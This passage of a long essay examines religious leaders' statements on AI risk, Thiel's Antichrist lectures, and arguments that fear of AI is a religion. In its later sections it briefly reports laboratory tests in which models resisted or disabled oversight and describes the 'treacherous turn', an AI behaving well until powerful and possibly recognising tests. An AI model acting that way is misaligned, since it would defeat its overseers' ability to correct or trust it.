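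The surveys do not show that the same people hold both attitudes. Suppose religiosity has a correlation of 0.3 with asking AI for advice and 0.2 with fearing AI's future. (The second figure is invented.) The correlation between asking for advice and fear must then lie in the range:

0.3 × 0.2 ± √((1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.2²)) = 0.06 ± 0.93

The value could be anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.99, so the religious people who consult chatbots could be the most afraid of AI or the least. Finding out would require measuring chatbot use and fear of AI in the same respondents, which neither *God or the Machine?* nor Zheng and colleagues' study appears to have done.

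Openness to AI advice could still matter for AI risk in its own right. Zheng and colleagues point to experiments in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's views on social issues through the sentences it suggested, without openly telling them what to think. A congregation might firmly oppose a machine seizing power by force, yet gradually let chatbots influence more of its moral decisions. A poll about killer robots would not measure that influence, which people who worry about gradual disempowerment would consider dangerous.

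## What religious bodies and leaders say about advanced AI

In their best-known statements on AI, religious leaders generally want limits on the technology. They write mostly about human dignity, weapons and the use of AI in ministry. They seldom mention superintelligence and hardly ever mention human extinction.

Their statements also differ in authority. An encyclical is one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching and addresses the whole Catholic Church. A resolution of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, expresses the opinion of the delegates at one annual meeting and does not bind any congregation. A joint declaration commits only the people who signed it.

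### Superintelligence and extinction

Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement on AI at a summit in Rome in October 2025. The signatories included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE), an American umbrella group, and Rabbi David Bashevkin of 18Forty. The statement, quoted in Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, sets out principles such as accuracy, transparency and privacy. It also draws a "moral red line" at superintelligence, defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories wrote that nobody should develop it "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public."

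A person could sign this without believing that superintelligence might kill everyone. The third condition would rule out even a perfectly safe superintelligence if most people did not want it. But the first two conditions do address loss of control, and they are about as strict as anything secular campaigners ask for.

The Vatican has been more explicit about extinction. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two of its departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI. *Antiqua et Nova* says that some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in autonomous weapons, which might threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity, and that this danger demands serious attention. That is hard to reconcile with the view that Christian doctrine makes human-caused extinction unthinkable. The note says less about AI that escapes control, because it treats superintelligence as a hypothetical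 that some people hope for and others fear.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), in May 2026. In it he called for robust regulation and for developers to put the common good before profit, according to Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*. On 30 October he gave AI scientists at the Vatican five points, each of which referred to a numbered paragraph of the encyclical, as Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, a newsletter that supports the pope, reports. News coverage of the speech gives them roughly as follows:

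- The future of AI depends on human choices, and people may have to reject some uses of it.
- Machines are tools, not persons, and should not have legal rights.
- Humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.
- AI should serve the common good.
- International institutions must put ethical principles into practice.

None of these is about extinction or superintelligence as such, although the first and third bear on both.

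Leo's guests were blunter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the meeting that the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines and that they themselves admitted success would probably mean a high chance of everyone on Earth dying. 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that cites the Holy See's press service, carries his warning and quotes a passage from the encyclical that may explain why Leo was more reserved. Leo wrote that the Church does not claim to offer a final opinion on many concrete questions and encourages honest debate among experts. A pope who holds this view would be unlikely to announce his own estimate of the probability of extinction, so his silence is poor evidence that he doubts the risk.

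### Catholic responses to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown in AI development. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI research. Gina Christian (2026) reported two Catholic specialists' reactions in *Experts*, an article for the Catholic news agency OSV News. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes an AI system that answers questions from Church teaching, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, thought the people closest to the technology knew best what it could do and that others should respect their judgement.

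Neither man was speaking for the Church. Leo came close to the same position in October without asking for a pause. Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026) reports that he called unease about AI legitimate and said that people knew which way to go but were not yet doing enough to get there. He also criticised those who treat AI development as a race to be won, in a passage that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes approvingly in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). Leo considered it most urgent to build institutions that could set shared standards, oversee developers independently and hold them to account. A slowdown would need much the same institutions, since rival companies and countries would want proof that the others had slowed down too.

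### War, responsibility and false worship

Catholic leaders have been most consistent about war. Associated Press' *Pope Leo XIV flags AI impact on kids' intellectual and spiritual development* reports that Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and that he called for an international treaty on AI. When Leo presented his encyclical, he described "very troubling voices" that had told him of weapons almost beyond human control, according to OSV News. He said AI needed to be "disarmed", and in October he urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Axios' *Faith leaders urge Congress to limit AI weapons* (2026) reports that other religious leaders have lobbied for similar limits.

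A ban on such weapons would close off the route to catastrophe that *Antiqua et Nova* describes. It would do little to stop a system built to write software from escaping its makers' control, or a terrorist from using a chatbot to design a virus.

Leo told the scientists that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. He uses this view to argue for tighter control. If machines are not persons, he reasons, people must answer for what machines do. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* quotes his worry that legal personhood would leave those who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity." The argument has practical force, because a company that can blame its model has less reason to test it. But it assumes that someone still controls the machine, and legal responsibility would matter little if a superintelligence had escaped human control.

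Leo also compares AI to the Tower of Babel, which people in Genesis built to reach the heavens, against God's will. He warns of a future "that excludes God and reduces the other to a means", objecting both to pride and to the way powerful people may use others.

The Rome signatories said people must refuse to worship AI, "no matter its achievements". The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* likewise calls it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place. After reports of contacts between Anthropic and the Vatican, Altman posted that giving AI models religious force or surrendering human judgement to them was "a real safety issue". People who revere a system are less likely to check its answers or agree to shut it down.

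### The evangelicals' divided emphasis

Southern Baptist leaders have put more weight on not being afraid. In 2019 the denomination's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. More than 70 leaders signed its 12 articles, which told Christians not to fear the future or any technology, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*. The signatories also acknowledged "potential risks posed by AI if used without wisdom and care", as quoted in Christianity Today. The drafters later explained on the ERLC website that they had not claimed to speak for all evangelicals.

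The last article comes closer to the argument from providence than any other official text here. The signatories expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities", but they did not fear what was coming because they believed nothing people create could thwart God's plan or supplant humanity as the bearers of his image. This could mean that AI will never wipe out humanity, or only that AI will never take humanity's special status in God's eyes, however many people it kills. In the article on war, the signatories denied that any nation or group has the right to use AI for genocide, which supports at least some fear of mass death.

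In 2023 delegates to the Southern Baptists' annual meeting passed what Baptist Press calls the first denominational statement on AI. They wanted Christians to approach the technology with hope, neither embracing it uncritically nor reacting in fear, but they also called on government and industry to develop and regulate it with great care.

The newest text, Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), is narrower and contains nothing about extinction, superintelligence or war. Jason Thacker, who also worked on the 2019 principles, was its principal drafter, and the presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries supported it. The statement warns ministers against passing off a machine's work as their own, uploading church members' personal data, and letting AI replace counselling or mentoring. It also says that God is in control of all things,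 including the development of AI, so nothing people create will surprise him.

A Southern Baptist who looked to denominational leaders for advice on AI in June 2026 would have found a great deal about sermons but almost nothing about catastrophe. It would be unfair to infer from this that the seminary presidents think AI is harmless to humanity. They were writing a guide for ministers, and a hospital's guide to using AI would probably leave out superintelligence too.

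The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) has been more active in politics. In 2025 it opposed a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. It also backed action on sexually explicit AI images and on chatbots that encourage self-harm, and recorded a podcast with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence. Kim wrote in a *Wall Street Journal* article that "we must shape AI before it shapes us." TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026) reproduces part of the article.

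It is less clear how central superintelligence is to the National Association of Evangelicals (NAE). Kim signed the red line in Rome, and in 2026 he joined other leaders in Athens to reaffirm the joint statement. But the red line is a separate demand from that statement, which the NAE described as centred on accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and human dignity. The NAE followed with its own policy statement on AI in autumn 2026. When Kim explained why churches were paying attention, he said that AI raised "the larger question of what does it mean to be human", which is about dignity more than survival.

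Evangelical institutions can address threats to human survival, as the National Association of Evangelicals did in its 2016 statement "Reduce the Threat of Nuclear Catastrophe".

### Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist voices

Judaism, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism have no equivalent of a pope, so their official positions are harder to identify. The document with the widest support is the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which the Vatican, Microsoft and IBM signed in 2020. Representatives of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, signed it in 2023. Leaders from several Asian religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. The signatories committed to transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Rome Call does not address superintelligence or extinction.

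In November 2024, leaders from Jama'atu Nasril Islam, an umbrella group for Nigerian Muslims, met leaders from the Christian Council of Nigeria in Abuja and agreed that religious leaders should help decide the country's direction on AI through education and governance. It is rare for a national Muslim body to take a position on AI jointly with Christians.

Individual writers have gone into more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* collects guest essays from several traditions. The Islamic essay defends people's freedom to refuse AI in their institutions and services, the Buddhist essay concerns freedom of attention, and the Hindu essay expresses hope that AI will advance welfare and spiritual growth. The essays represent their writers' views, not the positions of Islam, Buddhism or Hinduism as a whole.

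| Text | Main fears | Superintelligence | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical principles, 2019 | Lost dignity, bias, misuse in war | Not by name, though the signatories expect AI to surpass many human abilities | No |
| Rome Call, 2020 | Discrimination, unaccountable systems | No | No |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, 2025 | Lost dignity, war, concentrated power, false worship | Yes, as a hypothetical | Yes, through weapons |
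| Rome joint statement, 2025 | Loss of control, lost dignity, false worship | Yes, with conditions on building it | Not as a reason for the red line |
| Leo XIV's address, October 2026 | War, lost dignity, nobody answering for harm | Not one of the five points | Not one of the five points |
| Brentwood Statement, 2026 | Lost dignity, deception, loss of privacy | No | No |

### How campaigners and companies approach religious leaders

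Some of this concern reached religious leaders from outside. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark leads, runs a programme to help religious groups voice their hopes and fears about AI. It estimates that 84% of the world's population belongs to a traditional religion and argues that decisions about AI rest on "extremely unrepresentative beliefs". Its staff helped organise the Abuja meeting, and in July 2025 they supported a consultation in Nairobi for 25 African bishops and archbishops. Later that year they worked with a Hindu movement on a conference in Haridwar, India, and supported a new initiative on AI among Latter-day Saints. The institute also co-organised the October 2026 meeting at which Leo and Russell spoke.

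The institute's influence is clearest on superintelligence. In September 2025 the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti led a workshop with Tegmark, Russell and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The workshop produced an appeal to Leo for a ban on developing superintelligence. On 22 October the institute published its own call for a ban, to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. The Rome signatories set almost the same conditions the next day. One of them, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, had appeared on a panel with Tegmark that May, at an event where Moore also launched a letter to President Trump about AI.

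Because of this resemblance, the red line is weak evidence that religious belief leads people to worry about superintelligence unprompted. It is better evidence that religious leaders will take up the worry once somebody explains it to them, which refutes the claim that they cannot. The resemblance does not make the signatories insincere. People of every kind learn about AI from specialists, and the leaders in Rome gave their own reasons, starting with the belief that God made people in his image.

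AI companies have also sought out religious leaders, including through a series of meetings called the Faith-AI Covenant. At the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo thanked Christopher Olah, whom USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* identifies as a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope accepts Olah's invitation "to walk together" and listen to one another. The companies also have interests to defend. *The New York Times* later reported that Anthropic had tried without success to change the Vatican's position on whether AI could be conscious, and Leo's October remarks show that his view had changed little.

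Some investors have been hostile to Leo. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, accused him of "working for the Chinese Communists", according to Letters from Leo.

### What people hear from the pulpit

Official statements barely mention the end times, but some pastors do discuss them. In a *Wall Street Journal* column republished by Mint, Tim Higgins describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation and warned his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God." He thought AI surveillance would be useful to the forces of evil in the last days. Members' questions had prompted the sermon, and he said AI made members more anxious than anything else had in his roughly 50 years of preaching, including wars and the economy.

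Hutchinson nevertheless agrees with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead, and he hopes AI will find cures for diseases. He expects the rapture to spare him from the disasters to come, and told Higgins that the future "doesn't scare me, but it bothers me for the other people that aren't ready".

A preacher can be more alarmed about AI than the Southern Baptist seminary presidents and less willing to restrain it than the leaders who signed in Rome. He opposed a slowdown because of competition with China, a concern many atheists share, but his confidence in the rapture may make the risk easier to accept. Hutchinson also noticed that when people outside the church predict doom, his listeners conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. A warning from an AI company could therefore strengthen someone's belief in prophecy without increasing their support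 for regulation.

One sermon cannot show what pastors in general preach. A preacher can also link AI to Revelation without thinking much about AI. In Revelation 13, nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast, and preachers have identified barcodes, credit cards and microchips as that mark.

Thiel has used the same scriptures against people who worry about AI. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, he argued that the Antichrist might win power by promising to save the world from technological disaster, and he named the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of the type. On this view, strong international control of AI is the danger. The argument has some basis in Revelation, which describes a tyrant who rules the world, but it gives no reason to think that AI is safe. A Christian could fear both a world government and an uncontrolled superintelligence, and would then have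 to judge which was more likely.

### Whether leaders' statements change members' minds

Many churchgoers have probably heard no guidance on AI from their own church. In a December 2025 survey of 442 Protestant pastors by the research firm Barna, 94% thought churches should offer some guidance on AI, but 79% said their own church had none, not even informal advice (Christian Today, *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds*). Only about 12% felt equipped to provide it (Christianity Daily, *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI*).

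Members often know the technology better than their pastors do. In Barna's separate survey of 1,514 adults, 44% of practising Christians used AI "often" or "very often" in their personal lives, compared with 21% of the pastors. They were also much more relaxed about its religious uses:

| Positive about AI… | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Creating church programmes | 64% | 73% |
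| Interpreting scripture | 29% | 58% |
| Writing sermons | 27% | 58% |
| Giving spiritual counselling | 10% | 47% |

The gap on counselling is notable because the Brentwood drafters later told ministers that AI should never replace it. Barna's surveys predate that advice, so they don't show that members ignored it, only how far many members' views were from it. The surveys also don't show whether leaders can influence beliefs about catastrophe, where members have no personal experience to weigh against a pastor's opinion.

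Research on climate change is a closer guide. Li, Hilgard and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Overall, people who had heard of it were no more worried about the climate than people who had not. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, but conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics, whose pope and political allies disagreed, tended to rate Francis as less credible on the subject. In an experiment by Schuldt and colleagues, briefly showing Americans a picture of Francis made them slightly more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, though the experiment could not show how long the effect lasted.

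Leo may have an easier task, because in 2025 Republicans and Democrats disagreed far less about AI as a threat to humanity than about the climate. That advantage may not last, because in September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". Catholics who support him may soon have to decide whether to trust him or the pope about the danger.

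## Whether fear of AI is itself a kind of religion

People who reject warnings about AI sometimes call those warnings a religion. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who feared that AI would cause human extinction. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness. Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI to develop faster, blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

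Religious believers make the comparison too. *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023), published on the Discovery Institute's website Mind Matters, praises an article that likens AI developers to priests who prophesy doom and promise salvation. The institute promotes intelligent design.

As a reason to dismiss AI risk, the argument runs:

1. Warnings about AI share the structure of apocalyptic religion. A superior being is coming, it will bring doom or salvation, and a small group knows what to do.
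2. Such stories spread because they meet psychological needs, whether or not they are true.
3. So the warnings deserve little credence.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, comes closest to making the full argument that fear of AI is a kind of religion. The essay concludes that the warnings' resemblance to religion makes them less important for policy and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

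### Scholars who describe the resemblance

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular science books on robots and AI, whose writers were frustrated by the limits of the body and hoped to copy their minds into machines, where they could live forever.

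Geraci wrote about people who hope to live inside computers. Someone who has no such wish and thinks AI might kill everyone has little in common with them.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, thinks religious ideas enter predictions about technology through "epistemic osmosis", in which people who speculate about the future borrow familiar stories, often without noticing. In the Farsight interview *Deus in Machina*, she says these stories come mainly from Western European Protestantism, although some Hindus connect AI with the coming of Vishnu as Kalki. Her clearest example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that torments people who knew it might exist but did not help to create it. The scenario closely resembles a doctrine of hell, but the usual case for AI risk does not depend on this thought experiment.

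Singler calls herself "methodologically agnostic", meaning that she studies such beliefs without judging whether they are true. She does not treat the resemblance to religion as a reason to worry less about AI. In an essay on her own opinions, she says her position between AI "Doomers" and "Boomers" shifts with the issue. She worries most about environmental harm, exploited workers and the spread of unreliable machine-written text, and on the last she thinks she may be closer to the Doomers.

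In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) observe that artificial general intelligence, AI that equals human intelligence, always seems to lie in the future. They therefore think AI can be viewed as a millenarian project, one that awaits a total transformation of the world. But people can pursue a goal for a long time before achieving it, as they did with powered flight.

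The sociologist James Hughes comes closer to a criticism. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), he defines millennialism as the expectation that the world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one, and that a redeemer will raise up the righteous. He finds it in China and India as well as in Europe, and in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism. He argues that it biases how people assess catastrophic risks and what they think should be done about them. His essay appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book co-edited by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose later work did much to spread concern about superintelligence, so people who study these risks have long known about the problem. Hughes wanted them to correct for the bias, which makes sense only if there is a real risk to assess.

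### Gebru and Torres's criticism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies that they think drive the race to build AGI:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism, an early transhumanist movement;
- singularitarianism, which expects AI to bring a sudden break in history;
- cosmism, which imagines people merging with technology and spreading through space;
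- rationalism, the community that grew up around the web forum LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the motives for building AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and accuse the movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Torres's Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, calls the bundle of ideologies behind the movement "a 'religion' for atheists". In Torres's account, this religion offers a heaven in space and a form of resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen, and AGI is its god, or its demon if things go wrong. Torres thinks that the doomers, who fear AGI, and the accelerationists, who want it as soon as possible, belong to the same faith and are having a "clash of eschatologies".

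Torres opposes the paradise that AGI is supposed to bring as firmly as any doomer opposes building AGI now, and told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race would be one in which humans are marginalised and eliminated. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI and work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Citing Torres to show that AI is safe therefore misreads the argument.

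Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the acronym TESCREAL "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, doubts that the term tells us anything. Brennan points out that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone. Hughes himself co-wrote an article suggesting that the TESCREAL thesis is a conspiracy theory.

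Torres replies in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that these quarrels show the "narcissism of small differences". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, wants to halt work on superintelligence only until somebody knows how to give it human values. After that, he too would like it to transform people and colonise the universe. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky's worldview is otherwise nearly identical to an accelerationist's.

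The two sides may hope for the same future, as this account suggests. But they disagree completely about what will happen if companies build superintelligence soon, and governments need an answer to that question.

By Torres's own definition, people are TESCREALists only if they think humans ought to create a new, "posthuman" species. That excludes the Christian and Jewish leaders who opposed superintelligence in Rome in 2025, and presumably most members of the public who worry about AI. So even if TESCREALism is a religion, fear of AI is not the same as TESCREALism.

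### How much the resemblance proves

Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages and finds each of them in writing about AI. But a well-founded warning can pass through much the same stages. The first two columns of the table summarise Thelot, and the third applies the stages to the thinning of the ozone layer.

| Stage | AI | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Human bodies and minds are flawed | Fridges and spray cans release harmful gases |
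| Prophecy | AI will free us from our bodies | In 1974 two chemists warn that the gases will destroy ozone |
| Tribulation | People lose jobs and society is upended | In 1985 scientists report a hole over Antarctica |
| Existential risk | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity | Life on Earth could lose its shield against ultraviolet light |
| Intervention | A researcher works out how to align AI | In 1987 governments agree to cut the gases |
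| Utopia | Abundance and digital immortality | The ozone layer starts to recover |

The ozone story doesn't end in utopia, but Thelot's scheme is broad enough to include it. Thelot even gives scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second as an example of the fifth stage, and fitting the scheme doesn't make the asteroid threat imaginary.

The AI column also mixes claims from two groups, taking the prophecy and the utopia from enthusiasts and the existential risk from doomers. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise to arrive. Yudkowsky thinks it is avoidable, which is why he wants to stop AI development. The warnings are also not limited to a small group with special knowledge. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%.

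Sounding apocalyptic could still be some evidence against a warning. The strength of that evidence depends on how often true warnings sound that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 warnings of disaster are true. If 60% of the true warnings and 80% of the false ones sound apocalyptic, that makes 60 true warnings and 720 false ones. A warning that sounds apocalyptic would then have a 60/780 = 7.7% chance of being true, slightly below the 10% chance for all the warnings. If only 10% of true warnings sounded apocalyptic, the chance would fall to 10/730 = 1.4%.

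The first case seems closer to the truth. Any honest description of a danger to all of humanity will mention mass death, urgency and what people must do to survive, so it will sound a bit like the Book of Revelation.

### Where a belief comes from

The second argument is about why people believe the warnings. Torres left evangelical Christianity and then found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Other people may enjoy feeling that they live at the most important moment in history, or that they are among the few who can save the world.

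How someone came to hold a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because later experiments supported it.

The origin of a belief does matter when we have only someone's word for it. If Ruth, the imagined believer from earlier, fears AI only because her nephew does, and he believes every doomsday theory he hears, she should trust him less. But if he shows her a laboratory test in which a model disabled its oversight, she can judge the test for herself, and his gullibility no longer matters much.

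Psychological needs can also explain disbelief in AI risk. It is comforting to think that nothing terrible will happen, and people who invest in AI also have a financial reason to think so. The science writer Adam Becker thinks that predictions of doom serve the same interests as predictions of paradise, because both make AI seem immensely powerful. According to Religion News Service, he thinks even sincere doomers add to the enthusiasm they oppose. He may be right about that effect, but a warning can be true even if it helps a company sell its product.

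The comparison with religion is more useful as a warning about how people behave. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that each side is so confident that its view of AI "justifies almost anything". Torres notes that Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. After the attack on Altman's home, AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the violence, and Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction." People who believe that everyone's life is at stake may need firmer rules against violence than other people do, whether or not the danger is real.

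### Two hundred failed doomsdays

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. Every predicted date that has passed was wrong. These failures are weaker evidence against the next prediction than they seem. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to read the list, so any list of past extinction dates that a living person can read will contain only failures, however dangerous the world has been.

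The catch does not apply to most of the predictions on the list, because they are religious. Christians who expect Christ to return also expect living people to see it happen. Those witnesses could have recorded a correct prediction, so the failures count against the people who set the dates.

Even for extinction, our survival may be evidence of how large the risk is. The philosopher John Leslie describes a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds himself alive. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Suppose humanity had faced 200 independent moments of danger. If each carried a 1% chance of extinction, the probability of surviving them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each carried a 0.01% chance, it would be about 98%. Our survival therefore favours the lower figure by roughly seven to one. Philosophers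 disagree about whether this reasoning is sound when only survivors can do it.

Failed predictions of the apocalypse tell us little about AI, because no earlier generation could have built a superintelligence. The failure of a date calculated from the Book of Daniel is evidence about that method of prediction. Earlier forecasts about AI are a better guide to how far to trust current ones, and some of them were badly wrong. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. His mistake is a reason to be wary of exact dates, but it is weak evidence that such machines will be harmless when they come.

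### Telling a warning from a prophecy

A prophecy can fail as clearly as a scientific warning can. William Miller, an American Baptist, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers settled on 22 October 1844. When Christ did not return, some of them kept the date and decided that it marked an event in heaven. Miller's prediction was precise enough to test, but it lacked a mechanism that someone who did not share his reading of Daniel could check, and those followers did not accept that the result refuted it.

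The case for AI risk includes a mechanism, which is that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. When Bostrom argued this in 2012, nobody could test it on a capable system. Capable models might never have resisted oversight, but some have done so in the laboratory tests mentioned earlier. The theory's critics had less reason than its supporters to expect this result, though it does not show that AI will destroy humanity.

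Another part of the case, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", is harder to test. In this scenario, an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to. If bad behaviour is treated as evidence of danger and good behaviour as a sign that the AI may be pretending, no behaviour can count against the theory, and here the warnings most resemble a prophecy. Researchers can reduce the problem by studying a model's internal workings, or by comparing how it behaves when it seems to be observed and when it doesn't. They can't remove the problem completely, because a clever enough system might recognise that it is being tested.

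Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to score. The Delphi panel of specialists gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. The risks are surely connected, so the real chance is probably higher. Still, if no such catastrophe has happened by 2031 and no new safeguards have been introduced, that would be evidence that the panel's estimates were too high.

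### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel, who is a Christian, puts the comparison in religious terms in four lectures on the Antichrist, which he gave at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in autumn 2025. He had already discussed the tension between fear of Armageddon and the danger of world government in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2024). The Acts 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit, organised the lectures, and they were off the record, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025). Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures "surprisingly libertarian".

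The argument is roughly this:

1. Fear of catastrophe will lead people to accept a world government that promises peace and safety.
2. That government will be the tyranny of the Antichrist.
3. So people who try to restrain technology out of fear are helping the Antichrist.

Au-Yeung (2025) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the dangers Thiel describes include nuclear war, environmental disaster, engineered bioweapons and killer robots guided by AI. Unlike Andreessen, Thiel therefore doesn't need to claim that technology is safe. He objects to the remedy. The Substack writer cybelecanterel, in *Fear and Loathing in San Francisco*, quotes Thiel's definition of the Antichrist as "a luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel also called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg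 servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025).

International limits on technology need not lead to tyranny, though tyranny is reasonable to fear and a government that controlled all advanced AI would have enormous power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have monitored nuclear material for more than sixty years, and nothing like a world government has emerged. Thiel also has a reason to support some limits. If disasters make people willing to accept a tyrant, as the first step of his argument holds, then preventing disasters with modest rules should make a tyrant less likely.

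Singler told Farsight that Thiel slips between a literal Antichrist and a metaphorical one. How one could answer him depends on which he means. If he means a metaphor for global tyranny, step 2 is a political prediction, and he needs political evidence for it. If he means a person whom the Bible foretells, Christians can check his claim against the text.

The word "antichrist" appears in the Bible only in the letters of John, which apply it to anyone who denies that Jesus is the Christ. They don't mention people who oppose new inventions. Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians describes a "man of lawlessness" who proclaims himself to be God. This description could as easily make a Christian suspicious of people who want to build a godlike machine.

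Thiel gave the lectures again near the Vatican in March 2026, where they met what Fortune (2026) calls "institutional pushback". He has also co-written two essays on the subject for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. *Religion*, The Week's round-up of reactions, includes the accusation that he is cynically using the language of faith for his own ends. As a co-founder of Palantir, he does have a financial interest in light regulation, but neither his motives nor the doomers' psychology refutes either side's argument.

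Gene Veith, a Christian blogger, groups Thiel's theory with the ideologies he criticises. In Patheos' *TESCREAL* (2026), Veith calls TESCREALism eschatological, like Thiel's theory, and describes doomers and accelerationists as two of its sects. He quotes the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti, who thinks Silicon Valley's ideology has drifted towards post-humanism. Benanti evidently takes the danger seriously, since he led the 2025 workshop that appealed to the pope for a ban on superintelligence. A Christian can regard worship of AI as idolatry and still fear what people are building, because worshipping something doesn't make it harmless.

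### Whether religious language changes anyone's mind

Religious language might make people take AI more seriously or make the danger sound imaginary. Preachers who link AI to Revelation could alarm one congregation and reassure another that God is in control.

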